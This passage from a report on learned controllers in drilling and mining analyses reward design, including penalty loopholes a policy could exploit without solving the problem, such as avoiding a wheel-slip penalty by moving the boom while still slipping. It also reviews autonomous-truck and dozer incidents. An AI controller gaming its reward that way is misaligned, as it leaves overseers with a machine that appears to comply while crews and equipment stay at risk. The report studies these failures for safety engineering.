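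Even if the designers correctly set L at 15,000, the policy has to learn from the losses it encounters that slow drilling is worth more than fast drilling (18.5 points against 15). In 2,000 training hours of fast drilling, there is a 13.5% chance of no loss and a 27% chance of exactly one. With one loss, the estimated hourly risk is 0.0005, and fast drilling appears to be worth 22.5 points, more than slow drilling could earn with no losses. Fast drilling therefore looks like the better choice about 41% of the time.

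More simulated hours would help, provided that the simulator includes the causes of lost drill strings. Designers can also make losses artificially common. If they raise the risk of a loss during fast drilling to 0.05 an hour and count each loss at a fiftieth of its cost, 2,000 hours contain about 100 losses and the average penalty stays the same.

### Missing terms and wrong weights

Leaving out a penalty can make a machine less productive as well as less reliable. In *Continuous control of an underground loader using deep reinforcement learning*, Backman, Lindmark and colleagues (2021) trained policies to load blasted rock with a simulated 50-tonne Epiroc loader. They rewarded the policies for filling the bucket at the chosen spot, with a small penalty for energy use. They also trained a version without this penalty and ran each version for 953 loadings.

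| Average over all loadings | With energy penalty | Without energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 13.1 tonnes | 14.0 tonnes |
| Loading rate | 0.80 tonnes per second | 0.73 tonnes per second |
| Energy per loading | 1.12 megajoules | 1.55 megajoules |
| Failed loadings | 1% | 7% |

The version without the penalty did better on load, but it took longer and was more likely to get stuck in the pile with more rock than it could lift out, which was the usual cause of failure. The penalty indirectly discouraged getting stuck, because a loader straining against the pile uses a lot of energy. The comparison appears to involve only one trained version of each policy, so some of the difference may come from chance in training.

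A term with the wrong weight can be as harmful as a missing one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination* (2023) explains that if the fuel penalty was too large, the agent would learn to end each attempt as quickly as possible, and if it was too small, the agent would practically ignore fuel. The researchers started with a very small penalty, raised it as performance improved, and reduced it whenever the share of points inspected fell below 80%. Similarly, a drilling agent penalized too heavily for vibration could learn to barely drill.

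In the objective for their simulated rock-drill boom, Yan and colleagues gave each of two position errors a weight of 3 and the size of the command a weight of 0.005. The weights alone don't show how much each term matters, because that also depends on the units. If the errors had been measured in millimetres instead of metres, the same weight would have made them count 1,000 times as much. None of the three terms penalizes the boom for hitting the rock.

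The discount factor γ also changes the weights, although it is not part of the reward function. Backman and colleagues set it to 0.995 for a policy that acts 16 times a second. At the start of a 48-second loading, a penalty applied at the end counts for 0.995⁷⁶⁸, or about 2%, of its stated value. This matters less for a penalty applied at every step, such as their energy term. In drilling, damage may appear hours after the command that caused it, so the reward for a policy with a similar discount would need to include an earlier sign of damage.

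### Penalties that a policy can avoid without solving the problem

One of the ten terms in the reward function in *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* is a penalty meant to reduce wheel slip. It applies only when the wheels are slipping and the policy is moving neither the boom nor the bucket. Lifting either one usually helps the tyres grip, but any movement of either avoids the penalty, even if the wheels keep slipping.

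Another term rewards the loader for the weight in its bucket at every time step. On its own, this term would reward sitting in the pile with a full bucket. Penalties for inactivity and for getting stuck discourage this, but only if they are large enough.

The researchers also added a penalty to the reward to compensate for a known fault in their simulator, which calculates resistance only from the position of the bucket's tip. Without the penalty, the simulated policy could push the underside of the bucket into the pile without meeting any force. On a real loader, this could lift the front axle and damage the machine.

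In tests on a scaled-down real loader, the learned controllers filled between 71% and 94% of the bucket, with less wheel slip than a rule-based controller or remote human operators. The gap in the slip penalty evidently did little harm in those tests.

Backman and colleagues' formula has a similar gap. It multiplies the reward for filling the bucket by zero when the loader touches a wall or spins a wheel, which lowers the reward only while the bucket is filling. During the approach to the pile, the filling reward is already zero, so touching a wall does not reduce it. If rock is falling out of the bucket, the filling reward is negative, and spinning a wheel would raise it to zero. In the behaviour the researchers describe, the loader does not exploit either gap.

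There appears to be no well-documented case of a learned controller exploiting its reward on a working drill rig, earthmoving machine or process plant. This is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because few such controllers are in use and companies seldom publish their reward functions. A crew that saw only the machine's behaviour could also mistake an exploited reward for poor tuning.

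Adding a reward term for every fault found in testing is also risky. Molaei and colleagues warn that designing a reward by trial and error can tailor the behaviour too closely to one algorithm or training scenario. Their own reward is general and gives the policy credit for approaching the goal and staying there. A general reward leaves more for the policy to work out, but designers have fewer weights to balance than with ten specific terms.

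### The Baker Hughes drilling agent

Whitfield (2024), in *Automation initiatives show untapped potential in drilling optimization*, describes a learned drilling agent from the oilfield service company Baker Hughes. Its reward has four parts:

| Quantity | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Rate of penetration (ROP) | Positive if the agent drills faster than a baseline |
| Vibration | Negative if stick-slip follows a decision |
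| Bit wear | Large and negative if the bit wears out before the target depth |
| Depth of cut | Negative above a set threshold |

Depth of cut is how far the bit advances in one turn. It stands in for the risk of tool failure, because cutting too deeply can overload the bit in hard rock. It also has a direct relation to speed:

ROP = depth of cut × rotation speed

A bit that cuts 4 millimetres per turn drills 28.8 metres an hour at 120 turns a minute and 43.2 metres an hour at 180. If the agent controls rotation speed, it can therefore drill faster without exceeding the threshold. Fast rotation can make the string vibrate sideways, but the vibration term, as Whitfield describes it, penalises only stick-slip.

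The four terms also leave out well pressure and the removal of cuttings. Faster drilling produces more cuttings, so this agent could earn a high reward while cuttings filled the hole behind the bit. On a rig, another program or the crew would have to prevent that.

Baker Hughes built the parts of its drilling agent's reward from field and laboratory data, and checked its formulas for cutting forces against hundreds of full-scale laboratory drilling tests. The agent drilled only in simulation. In an idealised environment with no vibration or risk of breaking the bit, caution had no benefit, and the agent applied maximum weight and finished in half the expected time. It became cautious after the researchers added penalties, limiting the weight to control the depth of cut and then raising it gradually as the bit wore.

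### The wellbore-stability agent

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Prediction and Optimization of Open-Hole Wellbore Multiphysics Stability*, trained an agent to keep the walls of a well from failing before the crew lines them with steel casing. The agent chooses the density, viscosity and temperature of the drilling fluid. Its reward is

−α₁ × average instability risk − α₂ × (change in action)² − α₃ × number of settings out of range

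where the three α values are weights. The reward has no term for drilling speed, so its omissions are different. A denser fluid supports the walls but brings the pressure closer to fracturing the rock, while a lighter fluid makes a kick more likely. Neither event affects the score. Only the permitted range of densities, 980 to 1,080 kilograms per cubic metre, limits them.

The range penalty adds little protection because the software already converts each action into a setting within the range. The penalty could apply only if something, such as random exploration during training, pushed an action beyond its normal bounds.

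The instability risk is also a proxy. The researchers calculate it by comparing the stress and strain near the wall with the values at which the rock yields, and a rock exactly at both limits scores 0.5. They chose the formula rather than fitting it to a record of collapsed wells, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such wells would fail. The reward also averages the score over 200 hours, so a one-hour jump in risk from 0.4 to 1.0 would raise the average by only 0.003.

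For rock at a depth of 832 metres, the agent raised the density from 1,060 to 1,072 kilograms per cubic metre, which adds about 1 bar of pressure. Three other training methods with the same reward chose densities of 1,028, 1,069 and 1,070. The lowest of these would reduce the pressure by about 2.6 bar, and the system does not score kicks. A reward function therefore does not determine what a trained policy will do, even in the same rock.

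Song and colleagues found that the agent's settings delayed the first predicted instability by an average of 32% between 809 and 910 metres in a well in China's Bohai Sea. This result came from a neural network trained to reproduce a physics simulation, not from tests in a real well.

### The hole-cleaning planner

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin considered cuttings, which the Baker Hughes reward leaves out. *Well Construction Action Planning and Automation through Finite-Horizon Sequential Decision-Making* (2022) describes a system that scores plans for conditioning a hole, which means clearing it of cuttings so that pipe and casing can pass. It uses physics models of the well to predict the results, and the researchers compared a small number of plans instead of training a policy. A companion paper, *Intelligent Action Planning for Well Construction Operations Demonstrated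 for Hole Cleaning Optimization* (2022), adds a reinforcement-learning method that searches for plans by simulated trial and error.

The reward is a weighted average of three scores. The first measures the state of the well, using the height of the cuttings bed in four sections and the fluid pressure in five. The second penalises large changes to the settings. The third rewards ROP. The researchers included it because they saw that rewarding only a clean hole would push ROP to zero, since a rig that does not drill produces no cuttings.

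A score that adds speed to safety lets faster drilling offset a loss of safety. The researchers weighted the nine parts of the state score equally, so moving the pressure in one section from ideal to the worst category lowers that score by about 0.11. Raising ROP by two steps on a ten-step scale adds 0.2 to the speed score. If speed and the state of the well had equal weight, the faster plan would score higher despite the risk of fracturing the rock. The researchers gave the state much more weight in their demonstration, but they leave the choice of weights to people who know the well and allow them to change it during operation.

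The demonstration used data from a real well where poor cleaning had caused trouble with the casing. The crew's 50 minutes of circulation ended with a reward of 0.68, and the researchers simulated alternatives. Rotating the pipe faster scored 0.76. Pumping more fluid scored 0.77, even though it brought the pressure deeper in the well close to the upper limit, because in the formula, the cleaner hole outweighed the smaller pressure margin. Increasing both rotation and flow scored 0.79 with pressure close to ideal, so the highest-scoring of these three plans was also a sensible choice.

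Averaging within each section can hide a local problem. Suppose the safe range of equivalent fluid density is 1,400 to 1,600 kilograms per cubic metre. If nine tenths of a section is at 1,500 and the rest is at 1,650, the average is 1,515. The section counts as safe, but the rock may fracture where the density is 1,650. Scoring the worst part of the section instead of the average would reveal the problem.

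### Constrained reinforcement learning

The Baker Hughes agent and the hole-cleaning planner both combine safety and speed in a single score, so enough speed can compensate for some risk. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. The designers define a cost cₜ for each step as well as a reward rₜ, and training looks for a policy that will

maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, while the expected value of Σ γᵗcₜ stays at or below d

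where d is the limit. A common method subtracts λ × cost from the reward, raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Designers then specify how much harm is tolerable, and training finds the price in points.

In the fast-or-slow example, suppose the limit is an average of 0.0005 lost strings per hour. The best policy drills fast 44% of the time and slowly for the rest, averaging 24.4 metres an hour. The multiplier λ settles near 11,100, the break-even value calculated earlier. The policy meets the limit on average, but its risk during the fast hours is twice the limit.

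An average can also hide a severe event. If a controller must keep its average excess over the safe maximum pressure within 0.1 bar, it can exceed the maximum by 0.1 bar on every step, or stay within the maximum on all but one step in 1,000 and exceed it by 100 bar on that step, which could fracture the rock.

A limit at every step rules out the surge. In the drilling example, a maximum risk of 0.0005 in each hour would also rule out fast drilling, reducing the average to 20 metres an hour unless some intermediate speed met the limit. Such a limit is difficult to apply because the software has to predict the result of a command before sending it. A limit applied in training is also not guaranteed to hold in new conditions, which is one reason to add a safety filter during operation.

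Risk-sensitive objectives instead give more weight to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk, for example, scores a policy by its average result in the worst few per cent of cases. If a run lasts 100 hours and losing the drill string deducts 5,000 points, fast drilling averages about 2,520 points and slow drilling 1,950, ignoring the small chance of two losses. In the worst 5% of cases, every fast run loses its string and ends at −2,000. Only about a fifth of the slow runs in that group lose theirs, so their average is about 1,000. Slow drilling therefore scores higher on the risk-sensitive measure, despite its lower overall average.

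This score still depends on losses appearing in the data. With 100 simulated wells, the worst 1% is a single well. In the 13.5% of cases where 2,000 hours of fast drilling contain no loss, a constraint based on observed losses and a risk-sensitive score would both treat fast drilling as safe. Limits based on known physical quantities, such as pressure or torque, are less affected because the policy can learn them without losing a drill string.

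### Contracts, bonuses and wider limits

Companies can also reward speed more than safety, and designers may build that preference into the software. Under a day-rate contract, an oil company pays for the rig by the day, so it saves money when the crew finishes the well early. Under a footage contract, the drilling contractor earns a fixed amount per metre, so it benefits from drilling faster. Some contracts also pay a bonus for beating a target time.

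Whether fast or slow drilling is better depends on who pays for an accident. Suppose the penalty for a lost drill string in the earlier example is 50,000 points, well above the 11,100 at which slow drilling becomes the better choice. If the contractor earns the full point per metre but bears only 10% of the loss, its penalty is 5,000 points. Fast drilling is then better for the contractor but worse for the project as a whole. A controller tuned to the contractor's accounts would drill fast, as its owner intended.

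Suppliers mostly publish figures on speed, such as SLB's reported 60% rise in ROP. Whitfield lists record times for adding a length of pipe on rigs using automation from the equipment maker NOV, including an average of 3.41 minutes on a North Sea rig. These times don't measure how much safety margin remained. Chris Christopher of Patterson-UTI told Whitfield that customers used to ask about savings in time or cost, but now ask more about the appropriate time for a procedure and whether crews follow it. If this change is widespread, it would weaken the pressure for speed, although Christopher was speaking as a supplier.

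People can change the balance between speed and safety without retraining the policy. In the depth-of-cut example, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 millimetres at 120 turns a minute allows 36 metres an hour instead of 28.8. A crew behind schedule has a reason to make that change, and the policy will then drill as fast as the new threshold allows. The same applies to the maximum set points in Nabors and Corva's closed-loop system and to the adjustable weights in the hole-cleaning planner.

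There seems to be little public evidence on how often crews widen limits to meet a target. It would be fairly easy to collect, because the software can record who made each change and when. Companies could also require approval for these changes from someone whose bonus does not depend on drilling speed.

### When speed and safety improve together

Speed and safety do not always conflict. Much lost time comes from mistakes, stuck machines and damaged tools, so preventing these improves both speed and safety. Backman and colleagues' energy penalty, for example, reduced a learned controller's failures from 7% to 1% and also raised its loading rate, though only in simulation.

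The field evidence comes from conventional automation. Patterson-UTI worked with an oil company in the Permian Basin to automate the steps before and after adding a length of pipe, using software that follows a written procedure and has no reported learned component. The oil company expected more consistent work to reduce bit damage. Whitfield reports that these steps took substantially less time, and that compliance with the procedure was 84% for the steps that return the bit to drilling and 77% for those that lift it off bottom, against a target of 75%. Patterson-UTI has since installed the software on 30 rigs.

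The company also says drillers had more time for well control and safety. This is plausible, but compliance does not measure accidents, and Whitfield's article gives neither the earlier compliance rate nor figures for injuries, kicks or damaged bits before and after. The project is better evidence that automation can make work faster and more consistent than that it makes wells safer.

A company can use more consistent control to drill more safely or to drill faster. Suppose a bit is damaged when the weight on it exceeds 120 kilonewtons. If manual control varies by 20% around its target, the highest safe target is 100 kilonewtons. With automation that varies by only 5%, the company could keep the target at 100 and never exceed 105, or raise it to 114, which would drill faster but bring the peaks back to about 120. A reward based on ROP, with a penalty only above 120, favours the higher target.

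## Failures between the controller, other automation and the crew

A policy with a well-designed reward still has to work alongside people and other software, and their interactions can cause harm even when each part does what its designers intended. Haight and Burgess-Limerick argue that a risk analysis that looks only for failed components will miss such accidents.

In October 2018, two autonomous haul trucks collided on a ramp in a Western Australian open pit, although every component had functioned as intended. One truck had stopped on the ramp, and other autonomous trucks were passing it in a single lane. A worker got into the stopped truck, started it and drove up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position, so the other truck could not allow for it. Nothing in the cab warned the worker about this delay, and the worker could not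 see the other truck coming from behind.

The accounts of this collision and the mining incidents below do not mention any learned component. They describe machines that follow assigned routes, boundaries and operating modes, so they are best treated as evidence about automation in general.

### Wrong boundaries and unmarked intersections

An autonomous machine works from a digital map, which may not match the markings on the ground. On 27 May 2018, a mine changed the digital boundary for an autonomous blast-hole drill so that it could move to another part of its drill pattern. The new boundary was wrong, and the drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were operating other drills. Workers saw it behind a manned drill and called the control room. It stopped about 15 metres away, and no one was injured.

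The drill followed the digital boundary rather than the cones that marked the limit for people. The mine relied on someone to enter that boundary correctly and, when that failed, on someone to notice the drill. Software could catch some such errors by rejecting any boundary that overlaps an area assigned to manned machines, if those areas are also on the map.

A missing road marking contributed to a collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart at BHP's Jimblebar mine on 16 August 2014. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the control room directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but the mine had not signposted or marked the intersection on the ground. The driver of the oncoming water cart did not know the truck's assigned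 path, and tried to swerve on recognising it but could not avoid the collision. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 kilometres per hour, could not stop in time. The cart's driver had a screen for monitoring the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA also blames the collision on inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. A learned driving policy that took its routes from the same map could have made the same turn.

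### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a machine is in a different operating mode from the one a person expects. In June 2014, a driver was calibrating an autonomous truck on a haul road when it mounted the earth bank at the roadside. The driver had apparently switched the truck to manual mode by accident 15 seconds earlier. If so, the software was no longer steering and the driver did not know to take over.

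A more complicated case occurred in December 2019, when two autonomous trucks moved off while operators were trying to board them. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* traces the incident to the failure of a trailer that provided wireless coverage. Both trucks stopped, and staff believed the trucks had lost communication. Two operators went to recover them by hand. Staff also gave instructions to deactivate other vehicles in the area, because they believed none of the autonomous trucks could resume work.

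In fact, the two trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the system had placed a safety bubble, a zone that trucks must not enter, around those vehicles. When someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The two trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into the cab of one truck and took control, while the other operator moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

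The trucks had been in exception mode, in which a truck waits for a problem to clear, rather than suspended mode, in which people can safely approach. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not notice them. Deactivating the vehicles removed the only thing keeping the trucks stopped, though it must have seemed like a precaution. WorkSafe WA lists staff being able to override critical safety functions as a contributory cause, along with earlier communication problems that may have made people less wary.

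### Restart after lost communications

Two collisions also followed a reported loss of communications. On 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed into a parked one. Nobody was hurt. According to a newspaper account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the autonomous truck had stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection. When the connection returned, the truck's laser scanner detected the parked truck behind it. The autonomous truck stayed where it was at first, but then reversed.

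Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said, "This was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system." Burton reported for Reuters that the company was still investigating and declined to comment directly on the newspaper's report. *Not so autonomous*, an article on mining.com, also links the collision to a loss of wi-fi but names no source. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reject the denial and consider it clear that some kind of communication error occurred. Gaines's statement could still be narrowly accurate if the truck's software carried out its instructions and Fortescue did not count the wireless network as part of the autonomous system. That would not explain why the truck reversed towards an obstacle it had reportedly detected.

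The second collision happened in August 2023. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) says that an autonomous circuit lost communications while a truck was in position at a manned excavator. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications returned as the operator was getting back in, and the truck began reversing towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom away in time, and the truck damaged the cylinder that moves the stick. No one was injured.

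*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the mine as Goonyella, run by BHP Mitsubishi Alliance. The state's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the incident a failure in safety systems. Both can be right, because a truck can restart as designed under a procedure that does not check whether people are ready.

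The simplest restart rule makes a truck move when

it has an unfinished command, and no reason to stop is active

Under this rule, anything that clears the reason to stop also starts the truck, whether or not anyone has checked the area. A latched stop instead stays in force until a person releases it. It would have kept the two trucks stopped in December 2019 when the safety bubble disappeared.

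Latched stops delay restarts. If a brief network fault stops 40 trucks and the control room needs one minute to check and release each, the last truck waits 40 minutes. Sending people out to the trucks would also put them near machines that might move. A mine could use latched stops only where people or manned machines are nearby, but the software would then need their locations. The Queensland inspectorate asks mines whether they require contact with everyone on the circuit before a restart, and whether the system could detect that an excavator's operator is not in the seat.

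A drilling controller that resumes an old command can cause trouble even without moving any machinery near people. In the earlier managed pressure drilling (MPD) example, the choke pressure has to rise from 20 to 35 bar when the pumps stop. If the controller loses communications before the pumps stop and reconnects afterwards with the old set point, the bottomhole pressure is 441 + 0 + 20 = 461 bar, only 1 bar above the point at which the well takes a kick.

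### The dozer and excavator at Wilpinjong

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer at Peabody Energy's Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into an excavator with a person in its cab. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes several safeguards that depended on people knowing where the machines were.

Three Caterpillar dozers were pushing rock in assigned strips called slots. A trainee supervised them from a trailer, with an experienced operator instructing. Normally, the dozers worked one half of the area while an excavator cleared the other half and piled a bank of earth, called a windrow, between itself and the slots. The excavator operator spent part of the morning on another job. After a meal break at about 12:30, he discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the instructor, but not where each dozer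 was. He thought all three had moved to the southern end, but one was still working in slot 16, further north.

He resumed work at 13:30, moving south between the rock face and the windrow. Excavated material blocked his view of the dozer. At about 13:40, he passed the end of the windrow and entered slot 16 as the dozer was reversing. The trainee had just switched to another dozer and was trying to find out why it had stopped pushing.

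The dozer hit the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. It kept reversing towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. The system detected that the tracks were slipping and stopped the dozer about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator was not injured but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

The mine had two virtual boundaries around the area. One raised an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the other stopped dozers from leaving. The excavator and the dozer were both inside, so neither boundary could keep them apart. The excavator also lacked the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking system, so neither the dozers nor the trainee could locate it electronically.

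The mine had considered collision avoidance for manned machines in its risk assessment but decided that it was not reasonably practicable. After the collision, it fitted the excavator with a system that alerts at 25 metres and automatically stops a dozer at 20. If a dozer reverses at 2 metres per second, a person has only 2.5 seconds to respond between the alert and the stop, so the automatic stop is much more useful than the alert.

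### Excessive trust and too little trust

People can also come to depend on a safety function that was meant as a backup. In January 2018, an autonomous truck was turning at an intersection when a light vehicle approached from the opposite direction. The truck braked to a stop. The driver of the light vehicle failed to give way, passed within 10 metres of the truck and did not report the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop than failed to see it, but they infer this from the driver's behaviour.

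Experience can encourage excessive trust. Suppose a truck fails to stop once in every 1,000 times that someone drives in front of it. A driver who does this once a shift for 200 shifts has an 82% chance of never seeing a failure, and may reasonably conclude that driving in front of the truck is safe. If 100 drivers do the same, they will have an average of 20 failures between them.

Too little trust can also defeat a safeguard. Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, report that drilling crews switched off automated systems that were fully adequate for the operation. On an earlier project, a drilling crew refused to use a pipe-handling robot that its developers had designed without enough input from users, and the company sent it back to shore. Holen and colleagues also cite research by Sætren and Laumann that found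 signs that the crew was over-confident in a new automated drilling system. Crews therefore need to know when a system works and when it does not, rather than simply trust it more.

### Two controllers acting on the same variable

Two controllers that work well separately can be unstable together. Suppose the pressure in a well is 10 bar too high, and each of two programs corrects the full error it reads. Either program alone would remove the error in one step. Together they remove 20 bar, so the pressure becomes 10 bar too low, and the error runs

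10, −10, 10, −10, …

Programs with different targets can do damage that is harder to notice. In the earlier well, with 15 bar of friction pressure and 20 bar at the choke, one program might adjust the choke to hold 476 bar at the bottom while a second adjusts the pumps to hold 472, perhaps because its supplier used a more cautious estimate of the rock's strength. If each corrects a quarter of its error at each step, the pressure soon settles near 474 bar. This meets neither target, so the first program keeps closing the choke and the second keeps slowing the pumps.

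After 18 steps, the choke pressure has risen to 28 bar and friction has fallen to 5 bar. If friction varies with the square of the flow, the pumps are running at 58% of their original rate, which may be too slow to carry the cuttings out of the hole. But each program's error is only 2 bar, so an alarm on bottomhole pressure would probably not go off.

Giving one program sole control of the pressure would prevent this conflict. The other program could request a different target, and a person or a fixed rule would choose between the two targets. A policy trained alone in a simulator has not been exposed to a second controller, so adding one on the rig is a distribution shift. Training the policy alongside the other program can teach it to allow for that program's actions, but updating that program may make the training outdated.

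The Norwegian regulator Havtil reports a warning from Rodica Mihai, a senior researcher at the research institute NORCE, that systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently because they use different data and models. She treats automatic detection of these inconsistencies as an open question. Her team's article uses three hypothetical scenarios, including one with an AI-based MPD system, so it identifies possible failures but does not show that they have happened.

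### Late handover

Automation can hide a growing problem by compensating for it until it reaches its limit. Suppose, in the same example, that the well gradually fills with fluid that is too light, which lowers the bottomhole pressure by 2 bar a minute. The controller closes the choke to compensate, and the pressure stays at 476 bar. If the choke can add at most 50 bar, the controller reaches its limit after 15 minutes. If the crew takes over at that point, they have 8 minutes before the pressure falls below 460 bar and the well takes a kick.

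If the controller instead alerts the crew when the choke pressure reaches 35 bar, halfway to the limit, they have 15.5 minutes. They also learn about the problem while the automation is still holding the pressure, which makes it easier to look for the cause.

Interviewees told Holen and colleagues that drilling crews had worked with automated systems that switched off at their operating limits. The operator then had to decide what to do while poorly understanding what had been happening. They said automation that could help people choose the next step was still a long way off.

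### Studies of drilling crews and automation

Johnsen, Holen and colleagues (2021) found that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with its users. According to Havtil, their SINTEF study on human-centred design, published in English as *Automation and autonomous systems*, drew on literature, investigation reports, regulations and standards, information from the industry, and a workshop. These varied sources help identify problems, but the finding does not come from a controlled comparison, and companies that introduce automation gradually may also be better managed in other ways.

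Holen and colleagues' paper, presented at the safety conference ESREL in 2023, draws on interviews from the same project, so it is not independent confirmation. The 27 professionals interviewed included oil company and rig staff, suppliers and human-factors specialists connected with two drilling automation projects. Both projects involved decision support and semi-automated control, and one also introduced robots on the drill floor. The paper does not identify any of these systems as learned.

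Different suppliers had designed the screens in the drilling cabin, the automated process control and the robots, each with its own logic. The interviewees said this caused confusion, especially about alarms. New systems tended to add alarms, and projects did not always budget for fitting them into the existing alarm system. Human factors specialists often joined only in the last 10% of a project, too late to change the basic design. One project did better by involving users early and avoiding a fixed-price contract, which let it respond to needs that emerged along the way.

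A second ESREL paper, *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of work but contains no new field data. The researchers searched five databases in November 2022. Most of the 378 publications left after screening concerned transport, and the researchers analysed nine from the petroleum sector. These nine recommend automation that is predictable and gives the same response to the same command. The researchers acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence about specific design measures.

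The Norwegian regulator's staff reached a similar conclusion from their own work. SINTEF (2025) cites an analysis by Bergh, Teigen and Dørum (2024), which found too little focus on human factors in both development projects and operations. Bergh and Teigen had taken part in a five-day audit of automated drilling control on the rig Transocean Enabler, described in the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021). All three took part in a similar audit of the rig Askepott, described in the authority's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022).

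Audits give the regulator access to internal documents and staff that outside researchers rarely have. However, auditors look for shortcomings and choose which companies to visit, so their findings are weak evidence of how common a problem is.

In December 2025, Havtil audited the oil company Vår Energi's use of automated drilling. It found three regulatory breaches that it judged serious, concerning the qualification of technology, analyses and the handling of non-conformities. Havtil also observes that the industry does not always adapt its work processes when it introduces new automation. Havtil does not specify in its published summary whether the systems contain learned components.

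### What learning changes

A crew that works with a machine every day learns to anticipate it. A learned controller may make this harder, because it has no written rules that would let the crew look up what it will do next, and retraining can change behaviour they have come to expect. Cummings, cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, warns that systems using machine learning can fail in unexpected ways and need new engineering processes.

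The evidence for the first reason is mixed. The trucks in December 2019 followed written rules, but the operators who tried to board them still could not predict what they would do. The crews in Holen and colleagues' study struggled to understand what their automated systems were doing and why, although the paper does not describe these systems as learned. An engineer may be able to read a conventional controller's rules, but a driller rarely has the source code or the time to read it.

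Patterson-UTI's drillers had often overridden the written generator rules, but they ignored fewer recommendations from the learned network. This is weak evidence of trust, because the network also made fewer recommendations. It still suggests that getting well-timed recommendations can matter more to a crew than being able to read the logic behind them.

Written rules have a clearer advantage over neural networks when investigators need to explain a failure. WorkSafe WA could explain that removing the safety bubble had returned the trucks to autonomous mode, and the mine could teach that rule to its staff. With a neural network, investigators may reproduce the bad command but still not find a rule short enough to teach.

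The second reason is stronger in principle, but no published study seems to have examined a drilling or excavator crew before and after its controller was retrained. Like a written rule, a policy with fixed weights gives the same command for the same inputs until someone changes it, provided that it does not choose actions at random. Updates to conventional software can also surprise a crew, but an engineer who edits one rule can usually describe the change. Retraining adjusts many weights at once and can alter the response to situations that the new data never included.

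Average performance can hide such a change. Suppose an excavator policy starts slowing its swing 8 metres from a truck before retraining, but only 4 metres away afterwards. Both versions may stop safely and score the same in tests. But a truck driver who has learned to treat early slowing as a sign that the excavator has detected the truck may now think the excavator has not detected it, and pull away during loading.

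Engineers can look for these differences by running both versions on the same recorded situations. If the commands are similar in 98% of 10,000 situations, engineers have 200 left to inspect, and the crew could practise the most important of them before the update. Recordings cannot show how the new version's commands would change later readings, so engineers have to do some of the comparison in a simulator.

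Researchers could test both claims directly by asking crews in a simulator to predict the next action of a learned controller and of a conventional one with similar performance, then repeating the test after an update. Without such a comparison, there is good reason to expect retraining to cause surprises, but much less reason to assume that crews always find written rules easier to predict.

### Displays, training and staged handover

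Several of the incidents happened despite a display. The water cart at Jimblebar had a screen showing the truck's path, and the trucks in December 2019 had mode lights. In another near miss, a light vehicle and an autonomous truck stopped about 4 metres apart after the light vehicle's driver had been looking at a screen between the front seats. These incidents show that a display is a poor last defence, because it works only if someone looks at it at the right moment and understands it. Incident reports cannot establish that displays are ineffective, because they leave out the collisions that displays prevented.

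Placing displays better and showing less on them would help. At Wilpinjong, the overhead view of the area shared a screen with another system until the mine gave it a separate one. Mihai recommends telling the people running the operation what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, and telling supervisors its limitations. For a learned controller, a useful display might show the next planned command and how close the system is to handing over control. An explanation of the whole network would be much less useful during drilling.

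Holen and colleagues found that crew rotations had led companies to send untrained people offshore to use automated systems, and that some suppliers believed robots made training unnecessary. Crews wanted to practice in simulators, including as a team, in situations near the systems' limits. One supplier had built a full-scale test facility where operators could practice taking manual control. Developers and operators valued the facility, but the study did not measure whether it reduced errors.

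Practice matters more as automation takes over routine work, because operators have fewer chances to keep up their manual skills. Iversen and colleagues (2013, cited by Holen and colleagues) found that the risk of error rose with the degree of automation in simulations of partly automated drilling. Operators would also have to repeat their training whenever a learned controller was retrained and its behaviour changed noticeably.

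A staged handover gives the operator time to assess the situation before taking over. NORCE's researchers propose a method called Safe Mode Management, in which the system enters a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. This suits drilling because switching everything off, including the pumps, can itself cause a kick.

Choosing a safe state is difficult because it depends on what the rig is doing. Holding the choke still, for example, may be safe while the pumps run steadily but not while they slow down. The system also has to detect when the crew needs to intervene, which an undetected sensor error can prevent. NORCE's scenarios make a reasonable case for staged handover, but only trials with crews can show how much time people need and whether they use it well.

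## What the incident record shows about frequency and harm

Individual incidents show how an automated machine can go wrong, but estimating how often this happens requires a count of incidents, a consistent rule for what to count, and the machines' operating hours. Public sources rarely provide all three, and they hardly ever identify the type of software involved.

### The Western Australian count

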